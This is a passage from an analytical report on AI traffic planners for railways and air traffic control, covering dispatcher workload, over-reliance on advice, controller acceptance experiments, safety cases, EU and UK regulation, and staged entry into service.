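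In practice, the software replaces outdated advice, so the dispatcher would skip some recommendations instead of working through a queue. About 67 of the 120 would still go unchecked each hour. If the dispatcher had to approve each recommendation, none of those 67 would take effect, and the railway would lose the benefit of the good ones. If recommendations took effect unless the dispatcher vetoed them, all 67 would go through. The planner would then carry out about two bad recommendations unchecked every three hours if one in 100 is bad.

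The German pilots seem to show the first of these outcomes. Zieger and Richta found that advice goes unused especially in busy periods, when the team most wants it to help.

To check all 120 recommendations in the remaining 40 minutes, a dispatcher could spend only 20 seconds on each, which a better display might make realistic. The planner could also combine related recommendations. If closing a line produces ten of them, checking each separately takes seven and a half minutes, while a dispatcher might be able to judge one combined plan in three. Showing only the most important recommendations would save more time, but somebody has to decide what happens to the rest. If the planner carries them out, the railway has delegated those decisions to it.

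Automating one part of a railway can increase the workload of staff in another. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) examined trains that drive themselves between stops with a driver still on board. In a Dutch simulation in which people played several of the roles, workload rose for traffic and network controllers. A railway operator that introduces a planner should therefore measure the workload of everyone who must respond to it, including signallers.

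### Over-reliance, rejection and loss of skill

Operators rely too much on a planner when they accept bad advice that a careful check would have caught. The opposite mistake is to reject advice that is better than their own plan. Reducing one mistake can easily increase the other, since an operator who distrusts all advice will reject the good along with the bad.

Approval reduces total delay if

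b × c × B > (1 − b) × f × G

where b is the share of recommendations that are bad, c is the share of those that the operator catches, and B is the delay that each one would cause. On the other side, f is the share of good recommendations that the operator rejects, and G is the delay that each of those rejections adds.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are bad and each would cause an hour of delay. An operator who catches eight of them saves 480 minutes. If the same operator also rejects 5% of the 990 good recommendations, and each of those rejections loses two minutes, the total loss is 99 minutes, so requiring the operator's approval saves 381 minutes overall. If the operator catches only one bad recommendation and rejects just as many good ones, requiring approval loses 39 minutes overall.

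A better planner makes approval harder to justify on these grounds. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, even an operator who catches 80% of bad recommendations saves an average of 48 minutes per 1,000 recommendations and loses about 100. Approval could still be worthwhile if a bad recommendation might cause a collision, because B, the benefit of catching one, would then be very large. But the railway or air traffic service would need to know c, the share of bad recommendations its operators catch, before counting approval as protection.

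Operators can also lose situation awareness, the knowledge of where the vehicles are and what they will do next. A dispatcher who works through recommendations one at a time may stop looking at the corridor as a whole. Mussi and colleagues warn that current decision-support systems often add monotonous monitoring, which makes people less engaged. Europe's Rail lists boredom, fatigue and too little work among the risks of supervising automation. A dispatcher with too little to do on a quiet morning could still be overloaded after a signal failure.

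Skill may decline more slowly. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices*, Borst, Visser and colleagues describe a fear in aviation that more intelligent support will erode controllers' hands-on skills and expertise. If a planner handled 38 of 40 conflicts an hour, its supervisor would get a twentieth of the former practice, and the two remaining conflicts would probably be the hardest. The concern is plausible, but a limited search found no study that measured such a loss among controllers or dispatchers using a planner.

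### Advice that resembles the operator's own solutions

If operators reject good advice because it is unfamiliar, they should accept more advice from a planner that imitates them. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested this idea with 16 professional air traffic controllers in the MUFASA project. The controllers first solved conflicts by hand in a simulator. They later received what they believed was automated advice for the same kind of conflict. Half of the advice replayed their own earlier solutions, and the other half came from colleagues.

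The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, but still rejected them in about 25% of cases. Distrust of automation could explain the rejections, but so could inconsistency, since a controller who solves the same conflict differently one time in four would produce the same figure.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) followed this up with 14 Swedish participants, nine of them trainees. Each solved the same disguised conflict four times. Ten were consistent in all four attempts by a loose definition, but only three met a stricter one, always turning the same aircraft to the right. A controller's "own solution" in such an experiment may therefore be just one of several that the controller uses.

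In the follow-up, the researchers also tested whether the supposed source of the advice mattered by telling experienced controllers before each run that it came from either a colleague or a machine. In questionnaires, the controllers favoured the human source. However, most of the data came from four people, far too few to explain the 25%. Matching the advice to the participant's own style had only a small effect this time, although *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, which also covers nine trainees, reports that the trainees accepted matching solutions more often.

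*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* reports a larger experiment that used advice from trained models. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden for the MAHALO project and analysed the results of 32. A software agent handled routine traffic while the controller responded to one recommended turn per run. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering two conflicts, three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation.

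The kinds of advice differed in how closely they followed the controllers' own habits:

- Personal advice copied patterns in that controller's earlier solutions. The researchers derived it by hand because each person had supplied too little data to train a reliable model.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice ignored their habits. Reinforcement learning tuned a geometric method for keeping aircraft apart with as little deviation as possible.

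The table compares how strongly controllers agreed with each kind, and how far they moved the aircraft from the advised separation.

| Site and conflict | Separation aimed for by optimised advice | Agreement ratings | Mean change to the advised separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised above personal and group | Personal 1.62, group 1.52, optimised 0.54 |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference | No significant difference |
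| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised above group | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group above optimised | Largest for optimised |

The kind of advice had a large effect on ratings. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size calculated here from the published test statistics, was 0.34 for conflict A in Italy, 0.53 for A in Sweden and 0.61 for B in Sweden. The kind of advice accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the relevant variation in ratings, but no kind did well in all three conflicts. Personal advice was among the best rated in both Swedish conflicts but ranked below optimised advice in the Italian one.

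Westin and colleagues conclude that personalising advice makes it more acceptable to controllers. Their Swedish results mostly support this, but the Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice in one conflict and had no overall preference in the other. The separation that each controller likes to keep, which they also discuss, explains the results better. In conflict B in Italy, when the advice came with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual separation was close to the optimised advice typically left it unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. Controllers might accept a planner with an adjustable separation as readily as one that copies each person.

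Controllers sometimes have good reason to reject unfamiliar advice. Kent and colleagues point out that optimised flight paths can look erratic to controllers and be hard to express in standard radio phrases. A controller who rejects such a path may be avoiding a misunderstanding with the pilot, so it would be unfair to count every rejection of an efficient plan as a mistake.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

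The least detailed MAHALO display showed only the advised heading. The next added a diagram of the headings that other aircraft blocked, and the most detailed also gave reasons in words, including the separation the advice aimed for. The level of explanation had no significant overall effect, though more detail tended to reduce acceptance.

Westin and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because they think explanations should help the operator decide whether the advice suits the situation, even if that leads to more rejections. A controller who can see that the advice aims for 10.5 nautical miles can also see that this is far more than they would choose.

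That is a sensible aim, but the experiment cannot show whether explanations achieved it. Its seven measures covered acceptance, ratings, workload, response time and changes to the separation, but not whether controllers caught unsafe advice. In the 2015 follow-up, the researchers told participants that the advice would always solve the conflict. The experiments therefore measured how people respond to different adequate solutions, and provide little evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous one.

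Displays can help people diagnose a planner's faults, as when controllers noticed Hawk's errors in the study by Procter and colleagues described earlier. Falcon's display also showed its complete plans, which gave the controllers more to judge, but one called it "a lot to interpret". Hawk's display was easier to follow, but Hawk has no plan beyond its next clearance, so the controllers had to infer what it would do after that from its past instructions.

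Their trust also depended on experience. One controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. This is a reasonable way to judge a rules-based agent, which will repeat the same mistake in the same circumstances. It may work less well for a learned planner whose advice changes abruptly between similar situations, because a month of good advice might be a poor guide to the next case. The study was small and qualitative, and the controllers were only observing traffic, not responsible for it.

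### When the advice is wrong

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested several designs of a tool that helps airline pilots choose a diversion airport. Eight pilots used each design. In one scenario, designed as a trap, both the AI and the airline's preferences favoured Hanover, and the mistake was to choose it without considering the traffic there.

| Tool | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
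|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 of 8 |
| Three designs with AI | 6 of 8, 4 of 8 and 3 of 8 |

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) uses a one-sided test, by which a gap as wide as six to one would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The other two gaps could easily be due to chance, since gaps that wide would arise by chance 14% and 28% of the time. With three comparisons and only eight pilots in each group, even the largest gap needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

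The tool still influenced pilots when it made no recommendation. One design only highlighted unfavourable conditions, such as slightly wet runways, in red, and many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they judged the braking conditions acceptable. A dispatching tool that coloured late trains red could similarly draw attention away from a punctual train about to cause a deadlock.

In another decision, the AI recommended Casablanca, but almost all the pilots who had no AI also chose it, so the advice had no visible effect. Similarly, a railway that tested its dispatchers only on good recommendations could not tell the careful ones from the careless, because both would accept the advice.

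### What AI4REALNET has built and measured

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include Deutsche Bahn and the Swiss Federal Railways. *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's plans, which range from assistants for human operators to autonomous systems under human supervision. The plans also include "co-learning", in which people and software learn from each other.

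By September 2025 the project had built many of the parts. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report to the European Commission, lists new test scenarios for Flatland and the air traffic simulator BlueSky. A common display, the "hypervision tool", shows operators recommendations, the surrounding situation and measures such as robustness.

| | Railways | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|
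| Built | Learned planners that divide the task among several agents or levels | A search method that lets a supervisor guide how airspace is divided into sectors |
| Planned | Tests in two validation campaigns | Tests in two validation campaigns |
| Published results with operators | None found | None found |

The project has also defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, with procedures for measuring workload, trust and user experience. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* states that all results are to come from the two validation campaigns. According to the report to the Commission, the framework was demonstrated in all three sectors. These demonstrations are evidence that the software can connect to different simulators, but they don't show that dispatchers or controllers make better decisions with it.

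The only user evaluation in the publication list on CORDIS concerns a tool for managing congestion on power grids. The results might suggest good display designs, but they can't show how well a dispatcher would supervise a railway planner, because a grid operator's deadlines and options are too different from a dispatcher's.

The project runs until March 2027. In the presentation *AINETUS*, its coordinator, Bessa, scheduled component integration for April 2026 and software releases for March and September 2026 and March 2027. One component is meant to predict when an AI agent is about to fail. This could be especially useful under delegation, where a few minutes' warning would give the supervisor time to study the traffic. But Bessa presents it as part of a package for power grids, so it would need separate testing on trains or aircraft.

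### Whether approval is a safeguard or shifts blame

The best argument for human approval is that a dispatcher can reject a plan because of a problem that isn't in the data, such as the door fault mentioned earlier. Mussi and colleagues applied a European checklist for trustworthy AI to their use cases and concluded that people must keep the final decision to prevent critical failures. The MAHALO controllers also showed little sign of accepting advice automatically, since they often adjusted it to their own standards.

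The argument against relying on human approval is that it can make dispatchers responsible for a plan without giving them real control over it. Suppose a dispatcher has 20 seconds to review each recommendation, is given no explanation and accepts one that leads to a deadlock. The supplier and the railway can then cite the logged approval and blame the dispatcher, although nobody could have checked the plan properly in that time. Approval also adds little if the dispatcher's display and the planner use the same wrong train position, because the recommendation will look correct to the dispatcher.

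Formal authority does not ensure that an operator can supervise a planner. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that organisations write down a supervisor's competence, authority and responsibilities. Its air traffic example describes highly trained controllers who may change flight times and paths and are responsible for safety. Those conditions are necessary, but a controller who meets all of them still can't review a plan in the 11 seconds left by a slow-climbing aircraft. Mussi and colleagues accept that regulations increasingly require human oversight, but they consider it an open question how feasible that oversight is.

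Both arguments can be right about the same tool at different times of day. A dispatcher who gets 40 recommendations an hour and has a second source of information has a fair chance of catching a bad plan. At 120 an hour, the dispatcher would have largely stopped checking, but the log would look the same. An operator who wants to count approval as a safeguard should therefore have to show that it works at the busiest hour. Until then, it is safer to assume that dispatchers catch no bad plans when traffic is heavy, and to rely on the interlocking, limits on the planner and a plan for reducing traffic.

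### How to measure supervision

The most direct test of supervision is to plant bad recommendations among good ones and count how many the operators catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a usefully designed experiment with US military cadets and members of the public. Participants classified aircraft in ten scenarios, five fairly easy and five harder. They decided alone, then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and then decided again. The advice could be accurate or inaccurate, and its source could express high or low confidence.

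Recording both decisions, as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) does, separates the effects of good and bad advice:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The operator caught the error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Unjustified rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice helped |

Asking for a first decision also makes people think about the problem before they see the advice, so they may catch more errors than they would at work. A railway should repeat the test without that step. It should also take the planted errors from failures that stress testing has found, because dispatchers would spot absurd recommendations at once and learn to look for them.

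Bad recommendations should be about as rare in the test as in service, since operators who expect one in five to be wrong will be unusually alert. If one recommendation in 100 is bad, planting 30 bad ones takes 3,000 recommendations, or 75 hours at 40 an hour. If operators caught 24 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would still run from about 61% to 92%, even if all operators were equally good. The railway would also need separate results for disruptions, because a detection rate of 80% on a quiet day is weak evidence of the rate on a day with three times the advice.

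Most testing with planted unsafe recommendations belongs in a simulator, and doing it in live air traffic control would be indefensible. In a live railway control room, though, the software could withdraw a planted recommendation as soon as the dispatcher accepted it, before it reached the signaller.

Identifying unjustified rejections requires a reference plan. An optimiser can help by showing that a recommendation is within, say, 10% of the best possible plan under the optimiser's written rules. If dispatchers often reject such recommendations, they are either turning down good advice or know about something the rules leave out. ADA-PMB already collects anonymous feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which can show which advice is unpopular but not whether dispatchers were right to dislike it.

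Supervision by veto or delegation also requires tests of the supervisor's attention. Examiners could make the planner fail without an alarm and measure how long the supervisor takes to notice, or stop the simulation, hide the display and ask which two aircraft will come into conflict next. They could also order a takeover at a random moment and record whether the supervisor issues a safe instruction before the deadline for deciding.

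Operators' skill needs to be measured before the planner is introduced. They could handle a set of disruptions then, and similar ones every six months afterwards. Running the same scenarios with the operator alone, the planner alone and both together would show what supervision adds. If the two together let through as many serious errors as the planner alone, operator approval would not be working as a safeguard, however many recommendations the operators rejected.

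## What approval requires and how systems enter service

Simulator tests, proofs about networks and measurements of supervision each cover one part of a planning system. Before a railway or an air traffic service can use the planner, somebody has to show that the whole system is safe enough. They usually do this with a safety case, which consists of a claim that the system is safe for a stated use, an argument for that claim, and the evidence behind the argument. A safety case is a type of assurance case, like the one Project Bluebird's developers are building for their digital twin.

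The method Keane and colleagues use for the twin has seven kinds of element. The table applies them to a program that advises the dispatcher of the passing loop.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal claim | The program does not raise the risk of a collision between A and B |
| Context | Two stations and one loop; the program only gives advice |
| Strategy | Argue separately about normal working and signalling failures |
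| Property claim | In normal working, every recommended movement needs a route from the interlocking |
| Evidence | Tests of the route-setting process |
| Assumption | Staff do not follow the program's advice while the signalling is out of order |
| Justification | The display switches off when the signalling fails |

The assumption is the easiest row to challenge, because staff may want advice most when the signalling has failed.

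### One error with and without an interlocking

How much evidence a safety case needs depends on what happens if the planner is wrong and what would catch the mistake. If a planner proposes, once every 1,000 hours, a movement that would bring two vehicles into conflict, the safety case needs more evidence when no other system would block that movement.

When a dispatching aid proposes a train movement, the interlocking checks the resulting request. If the planner makes one conflicting proposal every 1,000 hours and the interlocking wrongly permits one conflicting request in 100 million, a conflicting movement gets through once in 100 billion hours. European railway law sets a design target of one failure per billion operating hours for technical functions whose failure could directly cause an accident with several deaths. The railway would still meet that target if the planner made 100 times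 as many conflicting proposals, or one every ten hours. By the 3/n rule, 30 hours of testing without a conflicting proposal would support that rate.

Signalling failures change the result. Suppose the signalling is out of order for one hour in 1,000, and staff following the planner's advice during that time catch nine in ten conflicting proposals. A conflicting movement would then get through once in ten million hours, 100 times more often than the target allows. Almost all the risk comes from the hours without signalling. A switch that removes the advice when signalling fails, and works 999 times in 1,000, would reduce the rate to once in ten billion hours. Engineers would do better to verify that switch than to spend years improving the planner.

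An air traffic agent that issues its own instructions has no interlocking to block unsafe ones, and under ICAO's concept, its developers cannot count collision avoidance systems on the aircraft towards its safety target. The agent has to meet the target alone. If the target is one loss of separation in ten million hours, showing that the agent meets it takes about 30 million simulated hours without a failure. If a controller had to approve every instruction and caught 90% of the unsafe ones, three million hours would be enough. At busy times, when the controller might catch none, the agent would still need the full 30 million.

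| | Dispatching aid | Air traffic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Likely result of one error | Delay or deadlock | Loss of separation |
| What stands behind it | Interlocking | Nothing that counts towards its target |
| Tolerable rate of conflicting commands | One in 10 hours | One in 10 million hours |
| Main evidence | Tests of connections, delay and deadlock | Proofs, very long simulations, exams and live trials |
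| Most doubtful assumption | Staff ignore it when signalling fails | The simulator includes every important hazard |

Apart from the railway target, these rates are only examples. The dispatching aid also needs evidence about deadlock, which the interlocking doesn't prevent. If the railway tolerated one deadlock a month, the aid would need about 2,200 hours without one.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies similar reasoning to AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need its own approval if something independent fully checks its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs evidence in proportion to the risk.

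### Railway rules

Regulation 402/2013, which is in force across the EU, sets out a common safety method for changes to the railway. The company proposing a change decides whether it affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. The regulation gives six criteria:

- the credible worst result of a failure, allowing for safety barriers outside the system
- how new the technology or its use is
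- how complex the change is
- whether the railway can monitor it in service
- whether the railway can reverse it
- how it adds to recent changes that were too small to count as significant

An interlocking helps a dispatching aid on the first criterion, but a learned planner's novelty and complexity count against it. If the company decides the change is not significant, it only has to document why. Otherwise it must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable, and an independent assessment body checks the work.

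A company can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways: by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. Learned traffic planners have no established code of practice. KI Dispo has been used for years in German control rooms, which might support a comparison for another advisory tool, but not for a planner that sets routes itself. The developers of such a planner would probably have to estimate the risk explicitly.

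European standards supply the engineering detail. EN 50126 covers reliability and safety over a system's life, EN 50129 covers safety cases for electronic signalling, and EN 50716 covers software. EN 50716 replaced the better-known EN 50128 in 2023, with a transition period of about three years.

EN 50129 requires more rigorous development for systems with a lower tolerable rate of dangerous failures. At its highest safety integrity level, SIL 4, that rate is between one failure per 100 million hours and one per billion hours. Interlockings normally have to meet SIL 4. A dispatching aid can stay below the lowest level, SIL 1, if the safety case shows that its errors cannot cause an accident.

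Staying below SIL 1 matters a great deal for a learned planner because the software standards call for engineers to trace each requirement through the design and code to a test. Engineers can do this for the program that runs a neural network, but not for the network itself, because no particular weight corresponds to "hold train 2". The standards are therefore easier to meet with Deutsche Bahn's architecture, in which a conventional protection system is responsible for preventing collisions.

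### Aviation rules and drafts

Aviation law already requires something close to a safety case. Under Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic service that changes its equipment, procedures or staffing must give a complete, documented and valid argument that it will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them. The authority decides whether to review the change based on how unfamiliar or complex the argument is and how severe the consequences could be. A learned agent that issues clearances would involve an unfamiliar or complex argument and potentially severe consequences. The UK kept a version of this regulation after leaving the EU.

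The EU also regulates the equipment itself. Under Regulation 2023/1768, EASA must certify equipment that supports air traffic control by enabling aircraft separation. This would probably include a program that proposes clearances.

These laws contain no detailed method for machine learning, so EASA is writing one. It divides AI by the role people keep:

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
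| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions | Background data analysis |
| 1 | Assists a person | A tool that recommends a route |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | An agent whose instructions a controller can override |
| 3 | Acts with little or no real-time human intervention | An agent that controls a sector alone |

Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between levels 2 and 3. Restricting such an agent to giving advice could lower its level, but the controller would still need to be able to judge the advice.

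EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, with guidance for levels 1 and 2, in March 2024. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It would therefore cover a network trained to copy a table, as ACAS Xu's networks were, but not one trained by trial and error in Bluebird's twin.

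The distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning matters because it affects what engineers have to check, even though the same finished network behaves the same way however it was trained. Supervised learning leaves a reference for checking the network's answers, while reinforcement learning requires engineers to examine the reward and the simulator as well.

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 (EASA, 2026). EASA accepted comments until 12 August. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's September summary does not list the second proposal among its publications.

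Developers can start certification before the rules are final. According to EASA's AI roadmap, the agency already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project. However, evidence that meets these conditions is not guaranteed to satisfy the final rules.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly preparing a development process for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. A limited search did not confirm that they had published it, so it is safer to treat it as a draft.

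The UK has no established route for approving advice from a reinforcement-learning agent in live airspace, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of an imaginary live trial. The CAA's guidance, CAP 2970, covers transparency, explainability and human oversight, but the case study describes it as incomplete. Keane and colleagues expect the CAA's guidance, as it develops, to align with EASA's.

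| Text | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulation 402/2013, railway risk assessment | Law in force |
| EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 | Published standards |
| Regulation 2017/373, changes to air traffic services | Law in force, with a UK version |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | No published edition confirmed |
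| CAA CAP 2970 | Published guidance |

### The EU AI Act in transport

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, but it treats the three kinds of transport differently.

| Sector | How the Act covers it |
|---|---|
| Road traffic | Lists AI safety components used to manage and operate road traffic as high-risk, with direct duties |
| Railways | Lists the EU law on railway interoperability among the product laws that keep their own approval systems |
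| Aviation | Does the same for parts of aviation law, and Article 108 extends its influence to future rules on air traffic management |

Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to railways and aviation. Instead, lawmakers must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write new rules for AI safety components in those sectors. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this instruction.

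A road signal planner is high-risk only if it is a safety component, meaning it performs a safety function or its failure would endanger people or property. A city could argue that its planner meets neither condition if the planner only chooses timings that the roadside controller can carry out safely and a conflict monitor provides backup. The argument would be weaker at a junction beside a level crossing, where a bad timing plan could leave cars queuing on the railway. If the planner is high-risk, the Act generally lets the supplier assess its own compliance, whereas a significant railway change needs an independent assessment.

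Some planners may not count as AI under the Act. Its introduction excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would exclude an agent like Hawk. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025 also exclude some software that improves or speeds up established mathematical optimisation. This exclusion might cover ADA-PMB, although its trained hints make that less clear. EASA's latest draft includes symbolic AI, so a rules-based agent could fall outside the Act's definition but still be covered by aviation guidance.

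Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

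The Act sets no minimum share of bad recommendations that supervisors must catch. Even if a supplier provides clear displays and a stop button, a dispatcher facing 120 recommendations an hour could miss most of the errors. EASA accepts in its September paper that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as road traffic and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date matters less for trains and aircraft, because their own rules have to change first.

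### Four stages of entry into service

By introducing a planner in stages, an operator can collect evidence while limiting the harm the planner could do. The operator first runs the planner on recorded traffic, then on live data, then shows its advice to staff, and finally lets it act within limits.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past days | Good results on days the developers have not seen, in a simulator that passes its accuracy checks | A fault that requires new code or training |
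| Shadow running | Answers arrive on time with late or missing data; experts have reviewed the disagreements | A missed deadline, or traffic outside the tested range |
| Advice | Staff catch enough planted errors at the busiest hour; randomised trials show less total delay | Staff miss too many errors, or total delay rises |
| Limited authority | Unsafe commands, deadlocks and takeovers stay within agreed limits before each extension | Any unsafe command, or more deadlocks than agreed |

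Limited authority could mean controlling one branch line at night, or holding trains for no more than three minutes. The limits should be simple enough to enforce outside the planner.

The operator should fix the triggers before the trial starts. Suppose a railway accepts an average of one deadlock per 1,000 hours. A planner that exactly met this limit would still cause four or more in about 2% of 1,000-hour trials, so four deadlocks would be a reasonable trigger. A planner with five times that deadlock rate would reach the trigger in about 73% of trials. For air traffic, one unsafe clearance in 1,000 hours should be enough to stop the trial. If the true rate were one in ten million hours, a trial of that length would have only a 0.01% chance of including one.

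The hypothetical trial in the case study includes a safety officer, CAA observers and a recording of every recommendation and response. Its oversight board would have no earlier trial of this kind to draw on when setting the conditions for continuing or stopping, and the case study does not specify who would have the authority to halt the trial. Someone whose career depends on the project's success would be a poor choice.

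An operator can return to its old way of working only if it has maintained it. If dispatchers no longer plan without the software, or the control room no longer has the old displays, the trigger for reverting would be hard to use. This is why the railway's common safety method includes reversibility among its criteria.

### What shadow running leaves out

Shadow running can expose data faults and unusual traffic, but it provides much weaker evidence about the planner's decisions because the vehicles still follow staff decisions.

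In the four-train deadlock described earlier, suppose the planner would send train 4 out of B at minute 11, but the dispatcher holds the train and prevents the deadlock. At minute 12, the planner receives a new snapshot in which train 4 is still at B and the line is working normally. The log contains one disagreement but no record of the blocked line that the planner would have caused.

A reviewer may also make the opposite mistake and reject a plan that would have worked. For example, a planner may propose a strange-looking turn to prepare for another instruction five minutes later. Because the aircraft never turns, the second instruction no longer makes sense.

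These differences accumulate even when a planner usually agrees with staff. If it has a 90% chance of agreeing with each decision, independently of the others, it has a 12% chance of matching 20 decisions in a row. In the other 88% of cases, the traffic under its control would have diverged from the recorded traffic by then, and everything after that point would have been different.

Project Bluebird's planned trial partly addresses this. As Karp and Iannotta describe it, live data would flow one way from the London Area Control Centre into the digital twin, where an agent would instruct simulated aircraft. Researchers would then compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty. The simulated aircraft can respond to the agent, so a bad instruction can lead to a simulated loss of separation. But the twin's models generate that response. Real pilots would not hear the instruction,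 and controllers in neighbouring sectors would not adjust to its effects.

Shadow running also does not test how controllers rely on the planner. They do not see its advice, so they cannot accept a bad recommendation or lose track of traffic while checking a good one. The advice stage has to test for these effects.

Shadow running also doesn't last long enough to prove that serious failures are very rare. A full year in one sector, or 8,760 hours, without a failure would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about one per 2,900 hours, far above one per ten million. A year would be more than enough for the dispatching aid's required 30 hours without a conflicting proposal and 2,200 hours without a deadlock, but shadow running cannot show deadlocks.

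### Whether Bluebird's shadow trial took place

A limited search found no published evidence of the Bluebird shadow trial. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* reported in 2023 that the project planned to run shadow trials before it ended in 2026, and that several years of operational trials might follow. Karp and Iannotta later reported that the hardware and software for the data link should be in place by Easter 2025.

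In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the trial as an aim and said the twin's ability to receive live data was under development. NATS announced two awards for the project in March 2026 without mentioning a trial. The researchers may have run it since then without publishing the results, but it cannot yet be cited as evidence for the agents.

The twin has entered service in a less demanding role. NATS used a platform built on it to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025 (NATS, 2026). This shows that the software can work outside a research group, but a mistake in this role affects a job application, and staff can repeat the assessment.

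Both agents' failures on safety in the trainee exam also give a reason to wait, because live data would not have corrected them.

### A staged launch in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a different approach with SMART, a tool that uses predictive AI to advise traffic managers, who manage the flow of flights across the airspace while controllers keep individual aircraft apart. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART started in a limited mode around three Washington-area airports in September 2026. FAA staff and local managers were to review its suggestions before acting on them, and the agency planned to extend it gradually.

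SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic and controller staffing, to anticipate congestion hours to weeks ahead. Published accounts do not establish whether its recommendations come from a learned policy, an optimiser or both, so its launch is evidence about staged entry into service but not about learned planning.

Don Beyer, a congressman from the area, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs". Phillip Buckendorf, head of the company that built SMART, replied in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the tool does not control aircraft and that a person makes every decision.

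A traffic manager would have to accept a bad suggestion from SMART before it took effect, and controllers would still separate the flights. But a poor plan could send too many aircraft into a sector at once, leaving its controller less time to catch other errors. A safety case should therefore include controller workload, even though FedScoop describes the tool as a way to reduce delays, not to improve safety.

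Washington is a harder place to start with SMART than the Berlin S-Bahn was with ADA-PMB, but the choice of staff involved may matter as much as the choice of airports. The US controllers' union said it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Without the union, the FAA may have missed problems that working controllers would have recognised.

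### Approval after retraining or a network change

Approval covers a particular version of a planner in a particular setting. The hypothetical air traffic trial freezes the policy so that evidence collected one week still applies to the program in use the next. In practice, developers will want to correct faults, and railways will change their tracks and timetables.

| Evidence | After retraining on the same network | After a track or airspace change, without retraining |
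|---|---|---|
| Safety case for the protection layer | Remains valid if its connection to the planner is unchanged | Repeat for the changed part |
| Checks of the simulator | Remain valid | Repeat for the changed part |
| Proofs about the neural network | Repeat | Still true, but may not cover the new situations |
| Counts of failures in simulation | Start again | Start again for the affected area |
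| Shadow running | Repeat | Repeat in the affected area |
| Tests of staff supervision | Repeat if the advice or its errors change | Repeat if new kinds of conflict appear |

Comparing the old and new versions of a planner on the same recorded days can show reviewers which decisions changed, but the old version's failure count cannot be carried over to the new one. If a retrained planner makes the same choice 99.9% of the time, a Magdeburg schedule with 5,000 decisions would still contain about five that differ, and any of them could affect all the traffic that follows.

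Some checks, such as proofs about small networks and tests on a fixed set of past failures, are quick enough to repeat after every correction. Supervision tests take far longer, so an operator might save several corrections for one larger release. If a fault were dangerous, however, the operator would have to withdraw the planner at once.

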